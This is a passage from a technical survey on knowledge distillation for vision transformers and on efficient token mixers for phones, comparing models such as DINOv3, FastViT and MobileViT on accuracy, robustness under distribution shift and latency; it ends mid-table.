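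That lack of built-in preferences hurts most when a class has few examples. In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) adapted DeiT to datasets in which a few classes have most of the images. The adapted version, DeiT-LT, also distils from CNNs, using images outside the teacher's training distribution. The aim is to give the ViT some of a CNN's robustness on rare classes.

### Matching internal features

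A student can also learn from what happens inside the teacher. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) traces this approach from FitNets, which matched the hidden layers of two networks, to later methods that match attention maps or the relations between images. Its own method matches the whole-image vector, the patch tokens and the attention maps together, so that the student learns to extract the clean image's features from a damaged version.

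The student's and teacher's features can't be compared directly, because their tokens have different widths. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues, 2026), both networks process the same image. A small two-layer network, the adapter, converts the student's tokens to the teacher's width, and interpolation evens out any difference in the number of patches. The method also rescales the teacher's features to a common mean and spread, because otherwise one kind of token, usually the class token, would dominate the loss. For the class token, the loss compares only the directions of the two vectors. For the patch tokens, direction counts for 90% and the size of the differences for 10%. Most applications of the finished student don't need the adapter.

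The choice of what to compare also determines what the student is free to get wrong. Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-RD*, show this for CLIP, a kind of network that learns from pictures with captions and gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. Such a network can classify without further training ("zero-shot"), by comparing a picture with the names of the classes. One way to distil it is to have the student reproduce the teacher's similarities between pictures and captions. But if a rotation R turns all of the student's vectors, for pictures v and captions s alike, then

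(Rv)ᵀ(Rs) = vᵀs,

so every similarity stays the same and this part of the loss doesn't change. The student's vectors can end up pointing in quite different directions from the teacher's. Chung and colleagues therefore also compare the student's pictures directly with the teacher's captions, and the other way round. With these and other added comparisons, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 55.4% to 57.2% for a ViT-Base student, and accuracy on shifted images rose by up to 2.0 points.

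### One very large teacher

DINOv3 is a family of vision models from Meta. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) first trained a ViT with 6.7 billion weights on about 1.7 billion images, without labels. During training, the network receives different crops of the same image and learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated average of itself. The researchers then trained the small models with the same loss, but replaced that average with the finished large model.

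Running the teacher takes nearly all the computation in this process. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, the teacher needs 3,550 billion operations, while ViT-Small needs 12 billion to process the image and roughly three times that for a training step. Siméoni and colleagues therefore train several students at once and share each teacher output among them.

The table gives the results at 512 pixels. ImageNet-ReaL is the ordinary ImageNet test set with cleaner labels. For all three scores, the network stays fixed and only a final linear classifier learns from ImageNet's labels.

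| Model | Weights | Operations (billions) | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6.7 billion | 14,515 | 90.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1,903 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| ViT-Large | 300 million | 721 | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 216 | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 79 | 88.0% | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| ViT-Small | 21 million | 63 | 87.0% | 60.4% | 50.9% |

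Siméoni and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer the strength of large models "with little or no loss of quality". That is true of ViT-H+, which they compare with the teacher in detail, and nearly true of ViT-Large. But Zhu and colleagues found that a ViT-Large takes almost a second to process a 512-pixel image on an iPhone 15 Pro's main processor, while a ViT-Small takes 98 milliseconds. Models that a phone can run at a useful speed lose a lot of quality, though the loss barely shows on ordinary test images. ViT-Small makes about a third more errors than the teacher on ImageNet-ReaL and more than four times as many on ImageNet-R.

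The size of the loss also depends on where the model is used. Siméoni and colleagues trained a second teacher on satellite images and distilled it into a ViT-Large. They added the same kind of decoder to both models to estimate forest height. On familiar terrain, each was off by 2.2 metres on average. At one set of new sites, the student was more accurate, with an error of 2.4 metres against the teacher's 2.6. In São Paulo, it was less accurate, with an error of 5.8 metres against 5.5, and it explained 42% of the variation in height, compared with 51% for the teacher.

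Against models of its own size, a distilled student looks much better. Siméoni and colleagues also distilled their teacher into ConvNeXts, a modern type of CNN, and compared them with ConvNeXts that had learned from the labels of ImageNet-22k, an extended version of ImageNet. Each pair has the same architecture, so it needs the same computation. These are the scores at 256 pixels, where the label-trained models do best:

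| Model | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, from labels | 89.3% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, distilled | 88.5% | 77.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, from labels | 89.6% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, distilled | 88.9% | 81.3% | 59.3% |

An engineer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would pick the label-trained model and give up 20 points or more on ImageNet-R. But the distilled models also trained on far more images, and more varied ones, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from distillation.

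Other small models can match or beat DINOv3's at classifying images. SigLIP 2, which learns from pictures with captions, has a ViT-Base version that matches DINOv3's 89.3% on ImageNet-ReaL and scores 80.6% on ImageNet-R and 66.9% on ObjectNet. DINOv3's version is far better at labelling individual pixels. A ConvNeXt can also run faster than a ViT. At 512 pixels, Zhu and colleagues measured 223 milliseconds on the iPhone for a ConvNeXt-Base and 305 for a ViT-Base. At that size the distilled ConvNeXt scores 78.2% on ImageNet-R and 61.3% on ObjectNet, slightly better than DINOv3's ViT-Base on renditions and slightly worse on objects in odd positions.

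### Several teachers merged into one

Meta's Efficient Universal Perception Encoder, which Zhu and colleagues presented in March 2026, combines three large models with different strengths. PEcore (1.9 billion weights) is strong at recognising what a picture shows, PElang (1.7 billion) at supplying a language model with visual information, and DINOv3's ViT-H+ at locating things precisely. Zhu and colleagues suspected that a small network lacks the capacity to reconcile three such different feature sets, so they distilled the three teachers into one large network, the proxy, with 1.9 billion weights. They then distilled the proxy into small students, first on images of a fixed size and then, more briefly, on a mixture of sizes.

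| Model | Weights | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy | Pixel labelling (mIoU) | Time on iPhone, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1.9 billion | 87.0% | 84.8% | 55.9 | – |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 84.1% | 79.7% | 52.4 | 55 ms |
| ViT-Small | 21 million | 78.2% | 69.8% | 46.6 | 17 ms |
| ViT-Tiny | 6 million | 66.3% | 50.5% | 36.7 | 7 ms |

Both accuracies are for ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour test assigns each picture the majority class of the ten training pictures with the most similar vectors. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well predicted regions overlap with the true ones, here on ADE20k, a set of everyday scenes.

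The ViT-Base student scores slightly higher than DINOv3's ViT-Base on the nearest-neighbour test (83.0%) and at labelling pixels (51.8), and it answers questions about images better when connected to a language model. DINOv3's ViT-Small scores slightly higher than the ViT-Small student on the first two tests. Zhu and colleagues don't give scores on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, so it is unclear whether merging the teachers makes the students more robust.

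It is also uncertain how much the proxy contributes. When Zhu and colleagues distilled the three teachers directly into a ViT-Base, ImageNet accuracy was practically the same as with the full procedure, but the pixel-labelling score was 41.9 instead of 52.4. Adding the proxy raised that score to 43.3, and most of the remaining gain came with training on mixed image sizes. They didn't test the three teachers with mixed sizes and no proxy, which might have done nearly as well on pixel labelling. The proxy helped more clearly with matching the same part of an object across two pictures, raising the score from 35.1 to 41.0 before any training on mixed sizes.

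A bigger proxy did not lead to a better student. Zhu and colleagues built one with 7 billion weights, using the largest DINOv3 model as one of its teachers, and it beat the smaller proxy on most tests. But compared with the smaller proxy's student, the ViT-Base student that learned from it scored only about half a point higher on some image tests, and lower on nearly all the tests with a language model. On questions about text in pictures, the score fell from 50.4 to 48.5. A student may learn less from a teacher much larger than itself, which researchers call the capacity gap. Zhu and colleagues think this is the likely cause, since the proxy has about 80 times as many weights as the student. They suggest using a chain of intermediate models but haven't tried it.

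A small student's limited capacity matters less when the task is simple. *AdaDINO* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled models with 300 million and 50 million weights on the ADE20k scenes. The smaller model scored 0.95 points of mIoU below the larger one when the objects were grouped into 9 broad classes, and 3.84 points below it with the full 150 classes. A drone that only has to tell water from land can therefore use a smaller student than a car that has to distinguish many kinds of road user.

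### Why agreement can end where the training images end

The distillation loss is an average over the training images, so it does not constrain what the student does with other images. Suppose a teacher recognises stop signs by their shape, their colour and the word on them. If every stop sign in the distillation images is red, a student that relies on colour alone can match the teacher on those images, but it will miss a faded sign that the teacher still recognises. A small student is especially likely to learn such a shortcut because it has less capacity to learn all three cues.

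A small model's close imitation of its teacher is weak evidence that it is robust. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than thirty distillation methods in which all kinds of methods performed substantially worse under distribution shift. It also cites Stanton and colleagues, who found that close agreement with the teacher doesn't guarantee good results even on new images of the kind seen in training.

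Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, put the role of the images into a formula. Under certain assumptions,

r(P′) ≤ r(P) + w(P′, P),

where r is a model's average loss, P the distribution of the training images, P′ that of the images in use, and w a measure of the distance between the two. A good fit to the training images makes the first term small, but only more suitable images can reduce the second. The formula is an upper bound, so a student may do better than it suggests.

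Zhou and colleagues tested this by distilling CLIP, which had been trained on a huge and varied collection of web pictures, using only ImageNet pictures. Plain distillation alone made a small CNN, with about a fourteenth of the teacher's weights, more robust than the best existing regularisation methods had. They judged this inadequate, so they created harder pictures. Their program slightly changes the pixels of an ImageNet picture in whatever direction most increases the teacher's error. A second network then rebuilds the picture from a fixed stock of visual elements, which turns the pixel noise into changes of texture and shape. If the teacher still recognises the result, the student is trained to match the teacher on both the new picture and the original.

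A ViT-Base trained this way reached 65.1% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. Siméoni and colleagues list 89.0% on ImageNet-R for a CLIP model of ViT-Large size, so the student probably scored more than 20 points below its teacher. DINOv3's ViT-Base, which learned from 1.7 billion images, reached 76.7%. The teachers and test procedures differ, but the ranking is consistent with the idea that the variety of the distillation images matters.

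CLIP's unusual robustness may come from the variety of its training pictures rather than from their captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP-style models trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were no more robust on shifted images than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, and far less robust than the original CLIP. If variety is the source, a student that sees only ImageNet misses much of what made its teacher robust.

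The teacher supplies the targets, so the images need no labels. Engineers can put months of footage from the actual camera, including rain and darkness, straight into the distillation set. But more images aren't automatically better. Zhu and colleagues got better results on almost all their tests with 1.7 billion carefully balanced images than with 2.5 billion from another collection. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher fails at night, night-time footage will teach the student the same failures.

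### Copying attention without copying robustness

Engineers often display a ViT's attention as a heat map over the picture to check that the network attends to the right object. If attention carried the teacher's robustness, a student could inherit that robustness by copying the teacher's attention. Earlier work had found that students that did this nearly matched the teacher on ordinary images but did worse on shifted ones. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, August 2026) investigated why.

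The teacher was a ViT-Small that had learned, without labels, to fill in missing parts of pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Ponnock trained more ViT-Smalls on the same pictures in three ways, with three random starts each. One group began from random weights and learned only from labels. Another began with the teacher's weights and adjusted them. The third, the attention-transfer group, began from random weights and had to match the teacher's attention in every head of every layer while learning from the labels. Because the teacher and students are the same size, the experiment tests the effect of copying without the effect of shrinking.

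Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on four shifted test sets divided by ordinary accuracy on the same classes, so 49% means that about half of the model's accuracy survived the shift. (Ponnock calls this ratio effective robustness, but it is not the distance from a trend line that Taori and colleagues use the term for.)

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Share kept under shift |
|---|---|---|
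| Labels only | 84.6–85.0% | 41.7–42.0% |
| Attention transfer, early stopping | 82.5–88.0% | 43.7–47.8% |
| Attention transfer, all 300 rounds | 87.9–88.5% | 48.5–49.0% |
| Teacher's weights, then adjusted | 89.0–89.3% | 49.1–49.6% |

These students copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly, ending up 97 times closer to it, by KL divergence, than the models that had started with the teacher's own weights. Yet they kept 1.8 to 5.8 points less of their accuracy under shift than those models did when training stopped under a common rule that ends it once ordinary accuracy levels off. When Ponnock let all three runs finish, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

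In the run that Ponnock followed most closely, attention had settled by round 24, while robustness was still improving near round 300. Stopping when ordinary accuracy levels off can therefore leave the student less robust than it could have been. But Taori and colleagues define robustness relative to a trend line that predicts it from ordinary accuracy. By that definition, robustness falls slightly as training continues, because ordinary accuracy also rises and the predicted robustness rises with it.

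Ponnock then altered the attention directly to test whether this would change robustness. An added penalty discouraged the tokens in a head from all attending to the same places. At its strongest setting, it increased the variety of attention by half the difference between the attention-transfer students and those that had started from the teacher's weights. At equal ordinary accuracy, models with and without the penalty differed in robustness by less than one point on average at each of the four settings, with no consistent direction. There were only three runs per setting, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, and the penalty could only make attention more varied. Within those limits, the result suggests that robustness depends on what the tokens contain rather than on which tokens exchange information. If so, an attention heat map centred on a pedestrian is not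 evidence that the network will recognise the pedestrian in fog.

Even after full training, the attention-transfer students scored 2.5 to 3.8 points lower on ImageNet-A than the models that had started from the teacher's weights. On corrupted images, the students scored 0.707 to 0.712, below both a model trained on labels alone (0.722) and one that had started from the teacher's weights (0.755). Ponnock tested only one run from each of those two groups on corrupted images, so the exact differences are uncertain.

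### When a more robust teacher produces a weaker student

Distillation can also aim to make the student resistant to attack. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a program keeps creating such images and the network learns to classify them correctly. It works best with large networks, so researchers have tried to pass their resistance on to small ones. In adversarial distillation, the program alters images to fool the student, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the altered images.

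Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that the most resistant teacher often doesn't produce the most resistant student. They trained the same student, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different wide CNN teachers. The two numbers in a teacher's name give its depth and width. Accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

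| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Attacks on the student that also fool the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |

The weakest teacher produced the strongest student. The capacity gap between teacher and student can't fully explain this, because the smallest teacher, WRN-28-10, produced the weakest student, which scored nearly ten points below the student of the much larger WRN-70-16.

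Lee and Chung attribute the difference to the values in the last column. If an attack on the student has no effect on the teacher, the teacher remains almost certain of the correct class. Its probabilities then contain little more information than the label, and the student loses the benefit of soft targets. Students of such teachers overfitted. Their accuracy under attack on new images peaked and then fell by 5 to 7 points before training ended, while that of the other students fell by 0.2 points or less. To test this explanation, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into a good teacher's outputs, and the student's responses to attack became steadily less stable. They then gave more weight to the images on which attacks also affected the teacher, and the students became more resistant without extra computation.

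These students were CNNs working on very small images, and ViTs may respond differently. Still, a teacher's robustness score is an unreliable guide to its student's. An engineer choosing a teacher should train a student from each candidate and compare how well the students withstand attacks.

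## Can self-attention be replaced by something cheaper?

Self-attention is the standard way for tokens to exchange information, but many small networks designed for phones replace some or all of it. The fastest of them match a plain ViT on ordinary photographs in about a quarter of the time. On harder images, networks that keep some attention tend to do better than networks that need as much computation but have no attention, though the choice of training images matters at least as much.

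### What attention does to the tokens

Self-attention gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' values. For token i, the result is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√w) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√w),

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and w is the width of one head (64 in DeiT-Small). Because the network computes queries and keys from the tokens themselves, the weights change with the picture. A patch of wheel can draw on a bumper to its left in one photograph and to its right in the next.

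In each layer, self-attention takes 2N²d multiply-adds to compare N tokens of width d and combine their values. These operations are only 8% of DeiT-Small's arithmetic at 224 pixels but 64% at 1,024, so replacing them with a method that needs less arithmetic saves much computation only on large images.

### Windows, reordered products and fixed weights

Swin Transformer (2021) divides the tokens into square windows, usually 7 by 7, and each token attends only to the m = 49 tokens in its own window. This reduces the computation from 2N²d to 2mNd, which grows in proportion to the image's size rather than its square. The windows shift by half their width in every other layer so that information can cross their borders, but it takes several layers to cross the whole image.

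Linear attention keeps the whole picture in reach and changes the order of the multiplication. Ordinary attention has to compare every query with every key first, because the exponential acts on each of the N² results. Suppose we replace exp(q·k/√w) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function that returns no negative numbers. Then

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ [Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ] / φ(qᵢ)ᵀ [Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)].

Neither bracket depends on i, so the network computes both once and uses them for every token. The first is a w × w matrix. Building it takes Nw² multiply-adds, and applying it to all the tokens takes another Nw². With h heads of width w = d/h, the total is 2Nd²/h, which has no N² term.

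Attention is less sharp with a simple φ because the weights vary much less. In ordinary attention, raising one score by 5 multiplies its weight by 148 before normalisation, so a token can pick out a single patch. With a simple φ, a table of fixed size also has to summarise the whole picture, however large it is.

Linear attention is not always worth using. *DualFormer* (Yokoi and Hotta, 2026) uses ordinary attention in the later part of its network, where few tokens remain. For 49 tokens of width 512, Yokoi and Hotta calculate that ordinary attention needs 1.2 million operations and linear attention 12.8 million, but they treat the full width as one head. With heads 32 wide, linear attention would need only about 0.8 million, though both this and the 1.2 million for ordinary attention are tiny compared with the rest of the layer.

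MLP-Mixer, a Google design from 2021, replaces queries and keys with mixing weights that it learns during training and then applies unchanged to every picture. A single N × N matrix of fixed weights would take N²d multiplications, half as many as attention but still quadratic in N. MLP-Mixer instead uses two smaller matrices with H hidden values between them, which take 2NHd. Since the weights are tied to particular positions, the network can't simply take a larger image.

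Convolution also uses fixed weights, but it combines only nearby tokens. A depthwise convolution handles each of the d numbers in a token separately, combining it with the corresponding numbers from the other tokens in a k × k square. This takes k²Nd multiplications. Pooling is simpler because it has no mixing weights to learn. PoolFormer, for example, averages each token with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square.

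The last column gives the cost in one layer of DeiT-Small's width for a 1,024-pixel image, with N = 4,096 and d = 384.

| Mixer | Multiply-adds | Weights depend on the image | Cost at 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 2N²d | Yes | 12.9 billion |
| Fixed N × N matrix | N²d | No | 6.4 billion |
| Linear attention, 6 heads | 2Nd²/h | Yes | 0.20 billion |
| Attention in 7 × 7 windows | 2mNd | Yes | 0.15 billion |
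| 7 × 7 depthwise convolution | k²Nd | No | 0.08 billion |
| 3 × 3 pooling | k²Nd (additions only) | No | 0.01 billion |

The other matrix multiplications in the layer take 7.2 billion, so the layer's total arithmetic is almost the same for the last four rows. The methods in those rows differ in how fast they run and in what the network can learn.

### How much does the mixer matter?

*MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021), the paper that introduced PoolFormer, argues that the general structure of a transformer layer matters more than its mixer. It uses the name MetaFormer for any network with layers of the form

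X′ = X + Mixer(Norm(X)), X″ = X′ + FFN(Norm(X′)),

where Norm rescales the tokens and FFN is the feed-forward network. Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, put this to a harder test. Their IdentityFormer has no mixer at all, and their RandFormer mixes tokens with random weights that training never changes. Yokoi and Hotta later tried the same networks on shifted images. All the networks in the table need 1.8 or 1.9 billion multiply-adds.

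| Network | Mixer | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary CNN | 70.6% | 3.7% | 34.2% | 23.0% |
| IdentityFormer-S12 | None | 74.6% | 5.1% | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| RandFormer-S12 | Random | 76.6% | 9.2% | 35.2% | 23.7% |
| PoolFormerV2-S12 | Pooling | 78.0% | 8.9% | 39.2% | 27.6% |
| CARE-S2 | Convolution and linear attention | 82.1% | 23.0% | 47.8% | 36.2% |

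Without any mixer, the network is still 4 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs, which is good evidence for the MetaFormer argument. But it does worse than ResNet-18 on renditions and sketches, so accuracy on ordinary photographs understates how much the mixer matters.

IdentityFormer and RandFormer also mix tokens more than their descriptions suggest. IdentityFormer shrinks the picture in four steps, each a convolution that combines neighbouring tokens. Yu and colleagues built another version shaped like DeiT-Small, without those steps, so that each patch passes through the layers alone. It reached 68.2%, against 79.8% for DeiT-Small. RandFormer's weights are the softmax of random numbers between 0 and 1, so each lies between about 0.6 and 1.6 times the average weight. Every token therefore gets something close to the average of the whole picture. RandFormer's success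 shows that a rough summary of the picture helps, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that MetaFormer works with arbitrary mixers.

CARE-S2 performs far better than the other networks, especially on the shifted images. But it is also larger, with 19.5 million parameters against about 12 million for the others. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, because Yokoi and Hotta used each network's published weights.

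### Networks built for phones

Most mobile designs combine convolution and attention. They work in stages, and each new stage halves the height and width of the grid of tokens. In FastViT, which Apple researchers published in 2023, a 256-pixel image has 4,096 tokens in the first stage and only 64 in the fourth. Attention takes a lot of computation in the early stages and very little in the last, so these designs usually start with convolution and use attention at the end.

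*FastViT* (Vasu, Gabriel and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off between accuracy and speed on an iPhone 12 Pro. With convolution in all four stages, the network reached 78.9% on ImageNet in 1.3 milliseconds. Using attention in the fourth stage raised accuracy to 79.9% and the time to 1.5 milliseconds. Using it in the third stage as well, where there are 256 tokens, raised accuracy to 81.0% but the time to 3.7 milliseconds. Larger convolution filters also let the network combine information from a wider area of the image, and they added less time than attention. With 7 × 7 filters and no attention, it reached 79.8% in 1.4 milliseconds.

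FastViT's own mixer, RepMixer, saves time by moving less data. A normal layer adds the mixer's output to its input, so the chip has to fetch the input again. During training, RepMixer computes

Y = DWConv(BN(X) + X),

where DWConv is a depthwise convolution and BN a normalisation step. After training, BN only multiplies and adds constants, so engineers can fold it and the extra X into the weights of a single convolution. The result is the same, but the chip reads the tokens once. Vasu and colleagues compared RepMixer with pooling in networks of equal operation count. RepMixer was 25% faster at 384 pixels and 44% faster at 1,024.

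Other hybrids from those years made different choices:

- MobileViT starts with convolutions, then runs attention separately on each of the four positions within 2 × 2 blocks of tokens, which cuts the N² term to a quarter. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Online Lightweight Vision Transformer*, list its largest version at 78.4% with 5.6 million weights.
- EfficientFormer pools in the early stages and uses attention at the end. Its designers chose the layout by timing it on a phone.
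- EfficientViT, from MIT, uses linear attention together with convolutions, mainly for large images.

In Vasu and colleagues' measurements, too, operation counts predicted speed poorly. With about 4.5 billion multiply-adds each, the CNN ConvNeXt-T took 3.7 milliseconds, DeiT-Small 5.3, Swin-T 9.3, and the hybrid CvT-13 62.6. Swin's windows reduce arithmetic, but dividing the tokens into windows and shifting the windows requires rearranging data, which probably explains why Swin-T was slower than DeiT-Small.

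With a distillation loss like DeiT's, FastViT-SA24 reached 83.4% accuracy in 2.6 milliseconds, and the largest version, FastViT-MA36, reached 84.6% in 4.5 milliseconds. EfficientFormer-L3 reached 82.4% in 3.0 milliseconds. These results remain hard to beat among designs with published phone timings, partly because newer papers often omit them. Yokoi and Hotta's DualFormer, from November 2026, reaches 83.0% with 3.2 billion multiply-adds, but they give no running time on any device.

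Some of the strongest current models for phones, such as the ViT-Base that Zhu and colleagues distilled from three large models, still use ordinary self-attention. Zhu and colleagues used a different phone and a different accuracy test, so their results aren't directly comparable with FastViT's.

### A distilled MobileViT on a Jetson

Hybrids also save energy on the small boards used in robots and drones. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT*, Tsuyuki, Bensaid and colleagues (2026) compared the smallest MobileViT with ResNet12, a small CNN, on a Jetson Orin Nano. They measured power at the board's supply input instead of relying on its software.

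| | Idle | ResNet12 | MobileViT-XXS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | – | 3.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Operations | – | 4.4 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Power | 4.0 W | 19.9 W | 14.0 W |
| Time per image | – | 3.6 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Energy per image | – | 72 mJ | 36 mJ |

Tsuyuki and colleagues report a 37% cut in "dynamic energy", but that figure is the fall in power above idle, from 15.9 to 10.0 watts. MobileViT also finishes sooner, so energy per image falls by 55% above idle and by half in total. The saving would be smaller with a camera that takes 25 pictures a second. If the board returned to idle between pictures, its average power would fall from about 5.4 to 4.7 watts, because most of that is idle power.

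The accuracy test was few-shot classification, in which the network sorts pictures into five new classes after seeing one example of each. ResNet12 got 70.8% right on a subset of ImageNet. MobileViT got 75.1% with the same training, and 85.1% after learning to reproduce the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 had already trained on ImageNet pictures, so the classes were not really new to it, which may inflate the 85.1% figure.

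The gain from distillation was much smaller on less familiar images. Distillation raised accuracy by 10 points on the ImageNet subset but by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, from 39.6% to 41.2%. On satellite pictures, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.8%. Tsuyuki and colleagues didn't test ResNet12 on these images, so it is unknown how swapping the CNN for the hybrid affects accuracy there.

### Cheaper mixers on harder images

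Replacing DeiT-Small with FastViT-SA12, a faster hybrid, seems to lose little accuracy. FastViT-SA12 takes 1.6 milliseconds on the iPhone instead of 5.3 and is slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs. It scores lower on ImageNet-A, with 17.2% against the 19.2% that *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports for DeiT-Small. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch it scores 42.6% and 29.7%, slightly above the 41.9% and 29.1% that *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) gives for DeiT-Small.

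The next table compares rivals of roughly equal operation count. All of them learned from ImageNet alone.

| Network | Mixer | Multiply-adds (billions) | iPhone 12 Pro | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Window attention | 4.5 | 9.3 ms | 81.3% | 62.0 | 21.6% | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| PoolFormerV2-S36 | Pooling | 5.0 | 3.5 ms | 81.6% | – | 19.3% | 45.2% | 32.8% |
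| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 4.5 | 3.7 ms | 82.1% | 53.2 | 24.2% | 47.2% | 33.8% |
| FastViT-SA24 | Convolution, then attention | 3.8 | 2.6 ms | 82.6% | 55.3 | 26.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| FastViT-SA36 | Convolution, then attention | 5.6 | 3.5 ms | 83.6% | 51.8 | 32.3% | 48.1% | 35.8% |

(The time for PoolFormerV2-S36 is that of the original PoolFormer-S36, which has the same mixer and operation count.)

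FastViT-SA36 is the best choice in every column for a phone with about 3.6 milliseconds to spare, but it is not unusually robust for its accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that in this range, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary images comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. FastViT-SA36 beats ConvNeXt-T by 1.5 points on ordinary images, so it should gain at least 12 on ImageNet-A, but it gains 8.1. The smaller FastViT-SA24 is more accurate than ConvNeXt-T on ordinary images and slightly worse on corrupted ones.

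Swin-T uses attention in every layer but has the worst results on corrupted images, renditions and sketches, possibly because confining attention to windows loses part of what makes it useful. *FasterViT* (2023) describes a network that links its windows through extra summary tokens. The network scored 8.4 points higher than a comparable Swin on ImageNet-A and 5.3 points higher on ImageNet-R. But it also beat a comparable ConvNeXt by 7.5 points on ImageNet-A, so the links between windows may not fully explain its gains over Swin.

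### Does attention make a network robust, or does the training?

Early comparisons found ViTs more robust than CNNs, but the ViTs were often larger or had trained on more data. To make the comparison fair, Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-Small, a ViT, and ResNet-50, a CNN with a similar number of weights, for 100 passes through ImageNet. DeiT-Small scored 76.8% on ordinary photographs and ResNet-50 scored 76.9%, but on ImageNet-A DeiT-Small scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%.

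DeiT's training recipe includes strong augmentation, which distorts and blends the training images, so Bai and colleagues tried parts of that recipe on ResNet-50. The best combination raised its ImageNet-A score to 6.3% and lowered its error on ImageNet-C from 57.9% to 52.3%, still behind DeiT-Small's 48.0%. Distillation from DeiT-Small didn't close the gap either. They concluded that the advantage came from the "self-attention-like architectures per se". They found no such advantage against deliberate attacks. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 matched DeiT-Small once it used the same activation function.

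A year later, two of the same researchers helped to challenge that conclusion. A ViT differs from a ResNet in more than attention, since it also cuts the picture into large patches, sees far in every layer, and has fewer activation and normalisation steps. Wang and colleagues transferred these other features to CNNs, matched the operation count to DeiT-Small's, and trained everything with DeiT's recipe. In one CNN, 16-pixel patches alone cut the error on ImageNet-C from 47.7% to 42.5%, level with DeiT-Small's 42.8%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. With all the changes together, their best CNN beat DeiT-Small by 0.5 points on ImageNet-C, 4.0 on ImageNet-R and 3.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. (The ImageNet-C figures in these two papers appear to be plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's, so they don't compare with the mCE values above.)

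Wang and colleagues left out ImageNet-A, where Bai and colleagues had found one of the largest gaps. ImageNet-A is a questionable test for comparing CNNs with ViTs, because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Other CNNs may share that network's weaknesses, and a ViT may score higher only because it makes different mistakes.

Training alone can also change which architecture is more robust. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests models on gradually stronger shifts, such as from photograph to painting. ConvNeXt was more robust than a standard ViT of similar size but less robust than DeiT3, a ViT with a more modern training recipe, even though ConvNeXt was more accurate than DeiT3 on ordinary images. VMamba, which replaces attention with a scan that carries a running summary across the patches, did about as well as DeiT3 or better. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language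 Models* (2025) finds ViTs more robust than ResNets among CLIP-style models, but those ViTs were also much more accurate on clean images.

Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between ConvFormer, which uses convolution in all four stages, and CAFormer, the same network with self-attention in the last two. ConvFormer needs 3.9 billion multiply-adds and CAFormer needs 4.1 billion. The counts are close because ConvFormer pairs its convolutions with matrix multiplications as large as those that attention needs. They trained both networks on ImageNet alone, and again after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes.

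| Network | Pre-training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
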